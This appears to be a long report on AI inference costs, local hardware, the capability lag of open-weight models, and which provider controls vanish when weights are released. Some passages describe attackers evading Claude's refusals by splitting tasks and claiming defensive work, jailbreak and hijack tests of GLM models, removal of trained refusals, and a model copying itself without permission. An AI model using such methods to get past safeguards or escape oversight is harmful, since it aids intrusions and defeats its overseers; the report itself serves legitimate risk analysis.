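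Many recent models need no separate draft model because their developers train extra parts that predict several tokens ahead, a technique called multi-token prediction. In one test by Patel and colleagues, it cut the cost of DeepSeek R1 from 25.1 to 5.7 cents per million tokens, a factor of 4.4. The saving can exceed the number of tokens per pass because the host can also enlarge the batch. In the H200 example, the chip can serve 16 users if each is promised 60 tokens per second. If each pass yields 2.5 tokens per user, the chip needs only 24 passes per second to keep that promise, so it can serve all 77 users whose data fits in memory.

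The technique helps less when the batch is large, because the arithmetic units are then busy and rejected guesses waste computation. Mixture-of-experts models can also lose much of the benefit with a single user. If neighbouring tokens were routed to experts independently, checking four positions in DeepSeek-V4-Pro would mean reading about 59 GB of weights instead of 25, or 2.4 times as much. This would cancel nearly all of the gain from generating 2.5 tokens per pass.

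### Separate machines for prefill and decode

When the same chips handle both prefill and decode, each new prompt interrupts the answers in progress. A host can instead use a separate group of machines for each phase and tune each group for its job. Sending the finished KV cache from the prefill group to the decode group takes 0.17 seconds for an 8.4 GB cache at 50 GB per second.

The two groups have to process requests at the same overall rate. If a prefill machine can handle ten requests per second and a decode machine can handle two, the host needs five decode machines for each prefill machine. vLLM's developers recommend measuring both rates separately and setting the ratio accordingly. But the right ratio changes with prompt length and with how much of each prompt the host can reuse, so one group can easily end up idle.

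On Nvidia chips, Patel and colleagues found that splitting the phases gave more tokens per chip at almost every response speed. Their tests do not isolate the effect of splitting, because the split systems usually also spread the model's experts over more chips. On AMD's MI355X, splitting helped only with large batches and made fast replies slower, probably because the software was immature. Six months later, Quilici and colleagues still found only slight gains on that chip with DeepSeek V4, and a much longer wait for the first token.

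### The same chip with newer software

InferenceX makes it possible to measure how much software contributes without any new hardware. SemiAnalysis reruns a test whenever its configuration changes, and SemiAnalysis' *About InferenceX* explains that every result links to a public record of the exact software and commands. Comparing two dates for the same chip, model and response speed leaves software as the main difference:

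| Chip | Model | Tokens per second per user | Period | Gain in output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B200 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50 | six weeks from April 2026 | 1.7× |
| GB300 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 40 | April to June 2026 | 2.1× |
| GB300, multi-token prediction | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 80 | April to June 2026 | 2.6× |
| B300 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 30 | April to June 2026 | 2.9× |
| B200 | DeepSeek R1 | some speeds | October 2025 to February 2026 | 2× |
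| H200 | DeepSeek R1 | whole range | four months from October 2025 | none |

The first row comes from *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* (Shan, Quilici and Chen, 2026), the next three from PyTorch, and the last two from Patel and colleagues. This is the cleanest available evidence that software alone can double a chip's output. The comparison is not perfectly controlled, because some of the new software also quantises activations to 4 bits instead of 8.

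Larger claims usually rest on unequal comparisons. PyTorch's headline fivefold gain compares a system that uses multi-token prediction with an earlier one that doesn't. SemiAnalysis reports a 110-fold gain in 26 days for DeepSeek V4 Pro on the MI355X. At the start, that chip gave each user 2.4 tokens per second and much of the work ran on slow fallback code, so most of the improvement came from getting the model to run properly.

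The gains are largest when a model or chip is new. The H200 was already near its peak, so its gains had run out. On the MLPerf benchmarks, Nvidia claims a 2.7-fold gain on DeepSeek R1 in six months on unchanged hardware, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia sets new MLPerf records with 288 GPUs*, while the cloud company Lambda gained at most 9% on the small and much older Llama 3.1 8B. The early improvement can't continue at the same rate, because a 1.7-fold gain every six weeks would come to about a hundredfold a year, and no chip has that much unused capacity.

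### DeepSeek's accounts for one day

Companies rarely disclose what it costs them to serve a model. DeepSeek disclosed its costs for a 24-hour period in February 2025, when it was running R1 and V3, a model of the same size that does not write out long reasoning. It used H800s, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. DeepSeek valued each chip at $2 an hour, which gave a daily cost of $87,072, equivalent to running about 1,800 chips all day.

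Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism* reproduces the token counts. At R1's prices, they would have brought in:

| Tokens | Number | Price per million | Theoretical revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input reused from the cache | 342 billion | $0.14 | $48,000 |
| New input | 266 billion | $0.55 | $146,000 |
| Output | 168 billion | $2.19 | $368,000 |

The widely reported profit margin of 545%, which DeepSeek calculated as a share of cost, comes from the $562,027 total. Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6* (2025) lists the reasons DeepSeek received less than that: V3 was much cheaper than R1, the website and app were free, and customers paid less at night. DeepSeek did not publish its revenue, so its real margin is unknown. The cost figure is also partly theoretical, since it uses an assumed rent for the chips and leaves out all other costs, including staff and training.

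DeepSeek's *open infra index* gives an average of 14,800 output tokens per second for a decode server of eight chips, or 1,850 per chip. Each user received 20 to 22 tokens per second, so each chip served almost 90 users at a time. The whole day's cost, including reading the prompts, works out to 52 cents per million output tokens. DeepSeek achieved this with large batches, separate machines for reading prompts and generating output, and a cache that supplied 56% of the input. It also accepted a response speed that many hosts would now consider slow.

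### What one person on one machine gains

Someone who runs a single conversation at home has nobody to share the weights with. The other techniques differ in how much they help:

| Technique | One conversation | Several agents at once |
|---|---|---|
| Batching | no gain | large gain while the caches fit |
| Continuous batching | no gain | gain when agents finish at different times |
| Paged memory | little gain | more agents fit |
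| Prompt reuse | large gain | large gain |
| Speculative decoding | large gain with a dense model | smaller gain as the batch grows |
| Separate machines | no gain | rarely practical |

Prompt reuse works better at home in one respect, because every request goes to the same machine. Suppose a graphics card performs 200 trillion operations per second and runs the dense 32-billion-parameter model. Without reuse, processing a 20,000-token history would take at least 6.4 seconds before every reply. If only 500 of those tokens are new and the card reuses its work on the rest, processing would take about 0.2 seconds.

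Serving a single user also leaves the most computing capacity idle for speculative decoding to use. At 4.5 bits per parameter, the model takes up 18 GB of the 32 GB graphics card described earlier and runs at up to 100 tokens per second. With a 1-billion-parameter draft model and 2.5 tokens per pass, the maximum speed rises to about 230 tokens per second.

One person can also run several agents at once. In AgentX, 44% of sessions used subagents, typically four, which work on parts of a task in parallel. With 1 GB of cache per agent, this card could generate 95 tokens per second for one agent and about 550 in total for eight, nearly six times as many. The owner therefore gets part of the saving that a host gets from serving many customers. Agents that start from the same text can also share one copy of its cache.

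However, the card has only 14 GB of memory left for caches, and agents tend to accumulate long histories. At 32,000 tokens, only one agent fits. The median request in AgentX is 142,000 tokens, and a single agent's cache at that length would take 37 GB at 16 bits, which is more than the card's total memory.

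## What local machines can run, and at what cost

In late 2026, privately owned machines range from phones with 8 GB of memory to workstations with about 750 GB, and they cost from about $1,000 to more than $130,000.

### Four classes of machine

In this table, speeds marked "at most" are upper limits, calculated by dividing memory bandwidth by the bytes read per token, with models stored at 4 to 4.5 bits per weight. Reviewers measured the other speeds.

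| Machine | Memory | Bandwidth, GB per second | Price | Model | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone (iPhone 16 Pro) | 8 GB | about 60 | $999 at launch in 2024 | Qwen3-4B | 27 at most |
| Gaming PC (RTX 5070 Ti card) | 16 GB on the card | about 900 | about $3,000 | Qwen 3.8 27B | over 60, or 4–5 if it overflows |
| Top gaming card (RTX 5090) | 32 GB | about 1,800 | under $2,500 in 2025, card only | Dense, 32 billion | 100 at most |
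| Shared-memory desktop (AMD) | 128 GB | 256 | about $4,000 | Qwen 3.8 27B | 21–24 |
| Shared-memory desktop (Nvidia RTX Spark) | 128 GB | about 300 | $6,999 | Qwen 3.8 27B | 26–31 |
| Workstation (Mac Studio, M5 Ultra) | 256 GB | 1,200 | $11,299 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 185 at most |
| Workstation (HP ZGX Fury) | 252 GB fast, 496 GB slow | 7,100 and 396 | from $132,000 | Mistral Large 4 | about 26 at most |

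On a phone, the model shares 8 GB of memory with the operating system and every open app, so about 4 billion parameters is a practical size. Phones also slow down when they get hot, and the ceiling doesn't account for this.

The measured speeds come from Tom's Guide's *I spent a week with Nvidia's RTX Spark mini PC*, which tested Alibaba's dense Qwen 3.8 27B. At 4.5 bits per parameter, the model's weights take up 15.2 GB, which nearly fills a 16 GB gaming card. Once the KV cache grows and some data moves to the computer's main memory, the card slows from more than 60 tokens per second to 4 or 5. The shared-memory desktops have less than half the card's bandwidth but don't have this problem with a model of that size.

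Both desktops were faster than the simple ceiling allows. At 256 GB per second, the AMD machine should read 15.2 GB about 17 times per second, yet it produced 21 to 24 tokens per second. The likely reason is multi-token prediction, which Qwen 3.8 27B supports. That would also explain why the speed varied between tasks, since some text is easier to predict several tokens ahead.

Laptops overlap with the desktops in price and memory. HP's RTX Spark laptops start at about $3,000 and cost up to $6,230 with 128 GB of memory, according to HotHardware's *HP Unveils GB300 Workstations And RTX Spark Windows Laptops*. *HP ZBook Ultra G3a Unlocks 160GB VRAM* (Lilly, 2026) describes an AMD laptop with 192 GB of memory, of which the graphics processor can use 160 GB.

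Prompt-reading speed also matters, especially for agents. HotHardware's *HP ZGX Nano G1n Review* (2026) compared AMD's chip with Nvidia's GB10, the chip in the DGX Spark desktop. The two generate text at nearly the same speed because their memory bandwidths differ by only 6%, but the GB10 reads prompts much faster. A person chatting would hardly notice the difference, since the machine keeps the earlier conversation in its cache, but someone using a coding agent would have to wait while the AMD chip read tens of thousands of tokens of new code.

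The same effect narrows the lead of Apple's Mac Studio, which has more than four times the bandwidth of a GB10 machine. In an agent test in Tom's Hardware's *Going deep on local AI performance benchmarking with Apple’s Mac Studio*, most of the work was reading prompts. The Mac finished in just under half the GB10 machine's time and used 16% less energy for the whole job.

HP's ZGX Fury contains a GB300, a chip normally found in data centres, and Clubic's *HP lance le ZGX Fury* notes that it needs its own 200 to 240 volt circuit. HP says it can run models with up to a trillion parameters at 4 bits, which is true, but models that large run slowly. Mistral Large 4 is 610 GB, so about 60% of it has to be kept in the machine's slow memory. If tokens use all parts of the model equally, the chip reads about 15 GB from slow memory for each token, which takes 38 milliseconds and limits the speed to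 about 26 tokens per second. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, at 142 GB, fits entirely in the fast memory, which raises the limit to more than 1,000 tokens per second. Kimi K3, at 1,400 GB, is too large for the two memories combined.

### The memory shortage

Most of these machines became much more expensive in 2026 because a worldwide shortage drove up the price of memory. Nvidia launched the DGX Spark, with 128 GB, at $3,999 in October 2025. It raised the price to $4,699 in February 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia DGX Spark gets $700 price hike as memory shortages bite*, and by October it was $6,995, as Funk (2026) reports in *NVIDIA DGX Spark 64 GB Reduces Memory to Stem RAM Price Increases*. That is 75% more than the launch price. Nvidia then introduced a 64 GB version at $4,999, which is more than the 128 GB version cost in February. The smaller version can easily run Qwen 3.8 27B, but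 not gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model whose weights alone take up about 64 GB.

Other makers raised prices as well:

| Machine | Earlier price | Later price | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| DGX Spark, 128 GB | $3,999 (October 2025) | $6,995 (October 2026) | 75% |
| AMD mini PC, 128 GB | $2,499–2,699 (February 2026) | $3,650 (October 2026) | about 40% |
| Mac Studio Ultra, 256 GB | $7,499 (previous model) | $11,299 (September 2026) | 51% |

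The AMD figures compare different brands, and Tom's Hardware Italia's *NVIDIA DGX Spark ancora più cara* notes that those prices had already risen by February. The new Mac also has a faster chip, although Engadget's *Apple Mac Studio (M5 Ultra) review* attributes most of the increase to memory prices and Apple's markups. Prices for nearly identical machines vary widely. HP's GB10 desktop cost $5,749 in October, while Tom's Hardware put a Dell equivalent at about $10,000 in November. HotHardware's *Dell Pro Max GB10 Review* listed Dell's version at $5,780 in April.

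For a new buyer, these increases offset part of the benefit of better models. Someone who bought a DGX Spark in 2025 avoided them and can still download each new model for free.

### Models that fit on one gaming card

In August 2025, Epoch AI compared the best open-weight models that fit on a single top gaming card with the best models of any kind. It estimated the memory needed at 4 bits as:

memory = 0.54 bytes × parameters + KV cache + overhead

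An RTX 5090 has 32 GB of memory. After about 7 GB for the cache of an 8,000-token text and 2 GB of overhead, it has room for a model of roughly 40 billion parameters. Epoch set the limit at 28 billion for the older RTX 4090, which has 24 GB. These limits are high for reasoning models, which tend to produce longer text. At 20,000 tokens, Epoch puts the cache at about 16 GB, which would leave room for only about 25 billion parameters on the 5090.

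Epoch then fitted a straight line to the record scores of each group over time and measured the average distance between the lines:

| Benchmark | Average lag |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index (several tests combined) | 6.3 months |
| MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU) | 7.3 months |
| GPQA Diamond | 7.4 months |
| LM Arena (users vote on pairs of answers) | 12.4 months |

Epoch concluded from these results that anyone with such a card could run models as good as the best of 6 to 12 months earlier. It warned that developers are more likely to tune small open models for particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer. The LM Arena result fits that warning, because people there vote on answers to their own questions, although voters also favor an appealing style. But small models were improving faster there than the best models, by 125 points a year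 compared with 80.

Epoch's later scores allow a rough check with a 2026 model. Its capabilities index combines many benchmarks into one number, and Epoch AI published these scores for models available at the end of February 2026:

| Kind of model | Best available | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Closed | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 156.6 |
| Open-weight, any size | Kimi K2.5 | 148.2 |
| Fits on a 32 GB card | Qwen 3.5 Flash, 35 billion parameters | 144.9 |

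Qwen 3.5 Flash is a strong model of the right size, though Epoch did not label any model as the best for a card. Qwen 3.5 Flash scores between Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) and OpenAI's o3 (April 2025). That puts it 10 to 12 months behind, at the upper end of Epoch's earlier range.

This check uses only one model, and Epoch's interval for its score runs from 141 to 151, so the lag could be only a few months. Epoch also scored the version Alibaba hosts, and a copy rounded to 4 bits for a gaming card might score slightly lower. The evidence therefore suggests that the lag had not shrunk by early 2026, but it cannot show whether the lag had grown.

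### Open-weight models of any size

The shorter lag that is often quoted is for open-weight models of any size, most of which do not fit on a consumer machine. Epoch found that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of three months from January 2023 to October 2025, and by four months from January to late May 2026. The 2026 gap averaged 8 points on the index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

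The four-month figure depends on a lenient rule. For each day, Epoch found the most recent record-setting closed model that was not significantly better than the best open-weight model. If the open-weight model has to score higher outright, the average lag grows to six months. Under that stricter rule, Kimi K2.5 was nearly seven months behind at the end of February, and Qwen 3.5 Flash was at least ten months behind. A person limited to one gaming card was therefore several months further behind than a company that could host a trillion-parameter model.

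Epoch says even these figures may be too low, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, which developers cannot practise on, and because companies with closed models do not always release their best ones.

In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, a SemiAnalysis study, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) split the history of language models into three eras and timed how long open-weight models took to match each era's first leading closed model on benchmarks suited to that era. In the reasoning era, DeepSeek's updated R1 took 8.5 months to match o1-preview. In the current era of agents, Kimi K2.6 took 4.8 months to pass Claude Opus 4.5. They conclude that the time has halved with each era.

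But a model can match the first model of an era and still trail the best current ones. Kimi K2.6 came out in the same week of April 2026 as GPT-5.5, which scored almost 7 points higher on Epoch's index. Cloutier and colleagues describe a cycle in which a closed company gets ahead with a new method and others then work out how to copy it. They also distrust their own benchmarks as a guide to daily work. Kimi K3 scored higher than Anthropic's Fable 5 on their combined tests, yet SemiAnalysis staff preferred Fable. Cloutier and colleagues attribute this partly to Anthropic's better software around the model and largely to the limits of public benchmarks, which developers can train for.

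Their preference reflects only one company's experience, but it matches Epoch's concern about small models. Both suggest that open-weight models are further behind the best models in use than test scores indicate. K2.6 and K3 have narrowed the gap quickly, but this matters less to owners of ordinary computers than it seems, because neither model fits on their machines.

### How many everyday questions a local model can answer

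Many tasks do not need the best model. Saad-Falcon and colleagues tested more than 20 open-weight models, each with at most 20 billion active parameters, on about a million standalone questions. Half were real messages to ChatGPT, nearly all the rest were reasoning problems, and about 38,500 came from benchmarks.

The best single model, gpt-oss-120B, answered about 71% of the questions. Together, the best models of 2025 could answer 88.7%, but this widely quoted figure assumes that somebody knows in advance which of the 20 models will get each question right. Luck also raises the figure, because with 20 different models trying, one will often be correct.

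The results for single models show what more memory buys:

| Model | Share answered | Smallest suitable machine |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 49.6% | Phone |
| Qwen3-8B | 57.5% | Gaming card with 8 GB |
| Qwen3-14B | 60.0% | Gaming card with 16 GB |
| gpt-oss-120B | 71.4% | Shared-memory desktop with 128 GB |

The machines in the last column are based on each model's size at about 4 bits per weight. A model small enough for a phone could answer half the questions, and one that runs on a desktop costing several thousand dollars could answer about 22 percentage points more.

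Success also depended on the kind of question. The best local model succeeded on 88.9% of the chat messages but only 64.9% of the reasoning problems. For chat, success meant that an AI judge rated the answer at least as good as one from Qwen3-235B, a larger open-weight model. The study did not compare those answers with the best closed models. Results on single questions are also weak evidence of how well models work as agents, although the researchers report similar patterns in a smaller test of longer tasks.

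The study's main measure, "intelligence per watt", divides the share of correct answers by the power the chip draws. It rose 5.3-fold from 2023 to 2025. About two-thirds of the gain came from better models and the rest from better chips.

Data-centre chips still run the same model more efficiently. Handling one question at a time, Nvidia's B200 was 1.4 times as efficient per watt as Apple's M4 Max and 1.6 to 2.3 times as efficient per unit of energy. Serving 64 questions together improved a host's energy efficiency another 11- to 20-fold.

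Saad-Falcon and colleagues nevertheless estimate that local machines could save a lot of money. They simulated a day with 80 million questions, sending easy ones to small models on Apple computers and hard ones to Qwen3-235B on an H200. When the system chose correctly 80% of the time, this cost 59% less than sending every question to the large model. Most of that saving comes from using smaller models, which a hosting company could offer too. Whether owning a machine saves money depends on how the cost of running a model locally compares with the cost of using the same model from that company.

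### Buying a machine or paying a host

Take the AMD desktop at $4,000, running Qwen 3.8 27B at 24 tokens per second. Suppose that it lasts three years with no resale value, draws 120 watts while working, and uses electricity at 17 cents per kilowatt-hour. A million tokens then take 11.6 hours and 24 cents of electricity. The full cost is:

cost per million tokens = purchase price ÷ millions of tokens over three years + electricity per million tokens

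The owner can also run several agents at once. With eight agents and 1 GB of cache each, the batching formula gives this machine about 88 tokens per second in total, and multi-token prediction might raise that to 100. Electricity then costs about 6 cents per million tokens.

| Use | Tokens per day | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| One conversation, 1 hour a day | 86,000 | $42.50 |
| One conversation, 8 hours a day | 690,000 | $5.50 |
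| One conversation, day and night | 2.1 million | $2.00 |
| Eight agents, 8 hours a day | 2.9 million | $1.33 |
| Eight agents, day and night | 8.6 million | $0.48 |

The same machine costs almost 90 times as much per token in the first row as in the last, because nearly all of the cost is the fixed purchase price. An hour of use means an hour of continuous generation, or 86,000 tokens, and few people generate that many in a day of ordinary chat.

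Suppose a host charges $1 per million output tokens for the same model, including the input that goes with them. The owner breaks even at:

tokens per day = purchase price ÷ (days of use × (hosted price − electricity cost per token))

With eight agents, that comes to 3.9 million tokens a day, which would take the machine nearly 11 hours every day for three years. The figure for a single conversation is 4.8 million tokens a day, more than twice what the machine can produce when running only one.

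Actual prices may well be below $1 per million tokens. The three hosts of the slightly larger Qwen3 32B charged between 10 and 44 cents, averaged over input and output. At 44 cents, even running eight agents locally day and night would not save enough to pay for the machine. At 20 cents, the electricity alone for a single local conversation costs more than the host charges.

Buying a more expensive machine does not make local inference more economical. The RTX Spark desktop is about a quarter faster but costs 75% more, so its purchase price adds 40% more to the cost of each token. The ZGX Fury costs $132,000, which would pay for six and a half years of a GB300 at the $2.30 an hour that SemiAnalysis' figures imply for a host. A firm would also need many users to keep the Fury busy.

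Claims that local models save money often compare them with a closed model. Against Claude Opus 5.5, at $20 per million output tokens, the AMD desktop pays for itself if it generates about 185,000 tokens a day, which takes just over two hours. But the buyer gives up a much stronger model, and could save more by paying a host to run Qwen.

People who already own a suitable gaming PC or laptop pay only for electricity, which costs almost nothing at ordinary levels of use, so they can leave an agent running without keeping track of usage fees. The reviewer at Tom's Guide used an agent to handle routine morning tasks through a messaging app. Others accept the extra cost of running a model locally because they want to keep their prompts private or use a model that no company can withdraw.

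## Which provider controls disappear, and what harm has followed

A developer loses some of its controls over a model when it publishes the weights, and provider oversight ends when a user runs the model on their own machine.

### Control by control

The table compares a closed model hosted by its developer, an open-weight model hosted by a company, and the same open-weight model running on a user's own machine.

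| Control | Closed, hosted | Open-weight, hosted | Open-weight, local |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity checks | The developer can require them | Each host decides | Nobody checks |
| Input and output filters | The developer can screen every request and answer | Each host decides | Only filters the owner installs |
| Logs and abuse detection | The developer can compare activity across all accounts | Each host sees only its own customers | Only the owner has logs |
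| Usage limits | The developer sets quotas | Each host sets quotas | Only the speed of the machine |
| Bans | A ban cuts off access to the model | A banned user can try another host | Nobody can ban the owner |
| Updates | The developer can fix a weakness for everyone at once | Each host decides when to update | The owner decides whether to update |
| Withdrawal | The developer can switch the model off | A host can drop the model, but others can keep offering it | Nobody can recall the copy |

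Hosted open-weight models are a middle case because a host can apply these controls only to its own customers, and a user who dislikes the rules can use the same weights elsewhere.

The refusals a developer trains into a model remain when someone downloads the weights, but people who have the weights can remove those refusals. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes the loss of the other controls as permanent, because copies can spread to private systems that nobody monitors.

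AISI lists privacy, permanence and adaptation to particular tasks among the benefits of openness. Some of its own safety research requires access to model weights.

### A campaign that a provider stopped

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) gives an example of these controls in use. In mid-September 2025 the company noticed suspicious activity in Claude Code, its programming tool. It concluded that a Chinese state-sponsored group was using Claude against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work.

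The attackers got past the model's own refusals by splitting the operation into small tasks that looked harmless and telling Claude that it was working for a security firm on defensive tests. Anthropic caught them because it could see the pattern across many requests. Over the next ten days it banned accounts as it identified them, warned affected organisations and contacted the authorities.

If the group had run an open-weight model on its own servers, Anthropic would have had no logs to search, no accounts to ban and no list of targets to warn. The targets could still have noticed the intrusion on their own networks, which is how defenders find most attacks that don't involve AI. The group would also have needed a model capable enough for the attack, and in September 2025 open-weight models were further behind closed ones than they are now.

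Anthropic's oversight did not prevent all the harm, because the attackers got into a small number of the targets before the company stopped them. This account comes from Anthropic itself, which published few technical details that outsiders could check.

### How far open models trail on cyber tasks

In July 2026, AISI ran two kinds of test on two leading open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, to find which earlier closed models performed about as well.

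The first had 70 separate tasks in areas such as finding vulnerabilities, reverse engineering and cryptography. Eighteen suited someone with a technical background but little security experience, 25 an apprentice, 19 a practitioner with three to ten years' experience, and 8 an expert. Each model had five attempts per task and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2, released in June, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both released in February.

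The second kind of test measured how well models could carry out whole attacks on simulated networks. The main test, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimates it would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each model made ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was released just under seven months earlier. The network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the results do not show that a model could attack a well-defended company.

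AISI bases its headline lag of four to seven months on these results. The lag was six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. The newer range fits GLM-5.2 better than it fits DeepSeek V4-Pro. V4-Pro did worse on the simulated network than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was released seven months earlier and was not at the frontier even then.

Other estimates are close. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports a study by Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, that put open models about 5.7 months behind. The study used ten professional security experts to estimate how long each of 291 tasks takes a person. The length of task that the best models could complete in half of their attempts had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, so a lag of that length means that open models manage tasks about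 half as long as those the best models manage.

Epoch AI combines several cyber benchmarks into one score. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August, scores 160, between GPT-5.4 (157) and GPT-5.5 (162). Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model known for its hacking ability, scores 165, and the best closed models score 171. Some of the scores are based on only a few tests.

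| Estimate | Open-weight model | Closed model at a similar level | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, separate tasks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| AISI, separate tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| AISI, simulated network | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | just under 7 months |
| AISI, simulated network | DeepSeek V4-Pro | below Claude Sonnet 4.5 | over 7 months |
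| The Decoder, on Lyptus | Open models in general | – | 5.7 months |
| Mantell and Stewart, on Epoch | GLM-5.3 | Between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 | 6–7 months |

AISI and Epoch seem to measure the gap differently, so Epoch's figure does not show that it widened after July. AISI counts from the closed model's release to the open model's release. Epoch's six to seven months match the time from the release of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 in March and April to Epoch's own publication in October. By AISI's method, GLM-5.3 was four to five months behind when it was released, which is close to Epoch AI's average lag of four months for general ability.

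Public release dates may also make open models look closer to closed models than they are. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* argues that American companies often test a model for months before releasing it, and that Chinese developers use those months to improve their benchmark scores. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore very probably have much better models internally than those in these comparisons. Unless defenders get earlier access, however, the public lag is roughly the time they have to prepare. Anthropic gave selected defenders early access to Mythos Preview. They used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026).

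AISI could not say whether open models would repeat the large jumps in ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. GLM-5.3 has since come close to both on Epoch's index. In August, Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that GLM-5.3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on one benchmark, CyberGym, which tests finding known vulnerabilities. GLM-5.3 trailed both models on a test of developing exploits.

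### Cheap tokens make longer attempts affordable

A model's price matters to an attacker, as well as its ability. At the developers' list prices, a full run on AISI's simulated network cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. On the separate tasks that Opus 4.5 and V4-Pro both always solved, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and V4-Pro cost 28 cents, a 45-fold difference. AISI ran the open models through other providers, so its actual costs may have differed.

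More tokens can also make a model more capable. In the Lyptus study, GPT-5.3 Codex could handle tasks that take a human about 3.1 hours when given two million tokens, and 10.5 hours when given ten million. Cheaper tokens therefore let an attacker with a fixed budget attempt harder tasks, even if the model does not change. Defenders who search their own software for flaws get the same advantage.

An experiment on Firefox suggests that a serious attempt might cost little. Mozilla publishes repairs for the browser's security flaws before the updates reach users. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave GLM-5.3 such repairs, and the model worked out how to exploit the original flaws in six recent Firefox releases. The attack used about $1,000 of computing and could have let an attacker read files and steal saved passwords from anyone who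 loaded a web page. The researchers ran a controlled test and attacked no real users, but they used real software that has about 200 million users, which makes their result stronger evidence than a benchmark score.

### What GLM's safeguards blocked

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the safeguards as well as the abilities of GLM-5.2. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) puts the model's general ability close to that of GPT-5.2, from December 2025, and its cyber ability close to that of Claude Opus 4.6. It was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, but it was well behind the best closed ones:

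| Model | ExploitBench | CTF-Archive |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 21.4% | 39.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38.1% | 48.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.7% | 70.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 57.2% | 65.6% |

ExploitBench uses 41 known flaws in the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code. It awards points for each stage of an exploit, from triggering a crash to taking control. CTF-Archive has 285 hard puzzles from security competitions.

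CAISI gave GLM-5.2 30 requests that openly stated a malicious purpose, and the model refused most of them. Its refusals held up moderately well when CAISI added publicly known jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting around refusals. But the model never refused on ten ExploitBench tasks, which asked for a working exploit without stating a criminal purpose. Security researchers make the same request for legitimate reasons, so wording alone isn't enough to distinguish them from attackers.

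SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, also found that GLM-5.2 refused none of its offensive cyber or dual-use biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not complete the cyber benchmark with it. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models, but less often than other Chinese models. CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct.

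CAISI notes that its tests measure only how easily someone can misuse the model through prompts, so they give a lower bound on how easily an owner who can alter the weights could misuse it. CAISI also found that none of 31 publicly known attacks hijacked GLM-5.2 when it was working as an agent with emails and documents. This resistance protects the model's owner against other people.

Anthropic's assessment of the successor, GLM-5.3, is harsher. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to bypass its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same attacks failed against safeguarded Claude models. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so its choice of tests should be treated with some caution, but CAISI's earlier finding about exploit tasks is consistent with these results.

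Z.ai at first tried to limit access to GLM-5.3. In mid-August, Axios reported that only selected security partners could use it, in controlled environments. By the end of October, Ament and colleagues described it as widely available. A developer can restrict access this way only until it publishes the weights.

### From the best open model to a laptop

The four-to-seven-month lag applies to models that an organisation with servers can run. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on H200, B200 and B300 chips in the cloud, and DeepSeek V4-Pro is too big even for the largest workstation described above.

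A strong model small enough for a gaming card was 10 to 12 months behind on general tests in early 2026. The AISI and Epoch comparisons don't test models this small on cyber tasks, where their lag could well be longer because attacks take many steps. The cyber lags therefore overstate what an individual can do privately at home.

A criminal group can instead rent servers for the few days it needs them, and the Firefox experiment cost less than most of the machines in the previous section. Renting leaves payment records, so it doesn't hide the user as well as local hardware does, but it still removes the filters and prompt logs.

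Cheaper inference also means that a stolen model, or one that copied itself to another system without permission, could run on a wider range of hardware. If a model needs a quarter of the memory, more machines can hold it, and a smaller share of those machines belong to companies that would notice it running. The largest models would still need specialised servers and a lot of electricity.

### Documented misuse

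Reports about malicious uses of open models often mix laboratory demonstrations with real attacks, and local models with hosted ones. These distinctions matter because a host could have stopped some of the real attacks.

In August 2025 the security company ESET described PromptLock as the first known ransomware powered by AI. It wrote its attack scripts with OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b, run through Ollama, a program for running models on one's own hardware. Researchers at New York University then said they had built the prototype as a research project. PromptLock shows that a modest local model can be used in such an attack, but it has no known victims.

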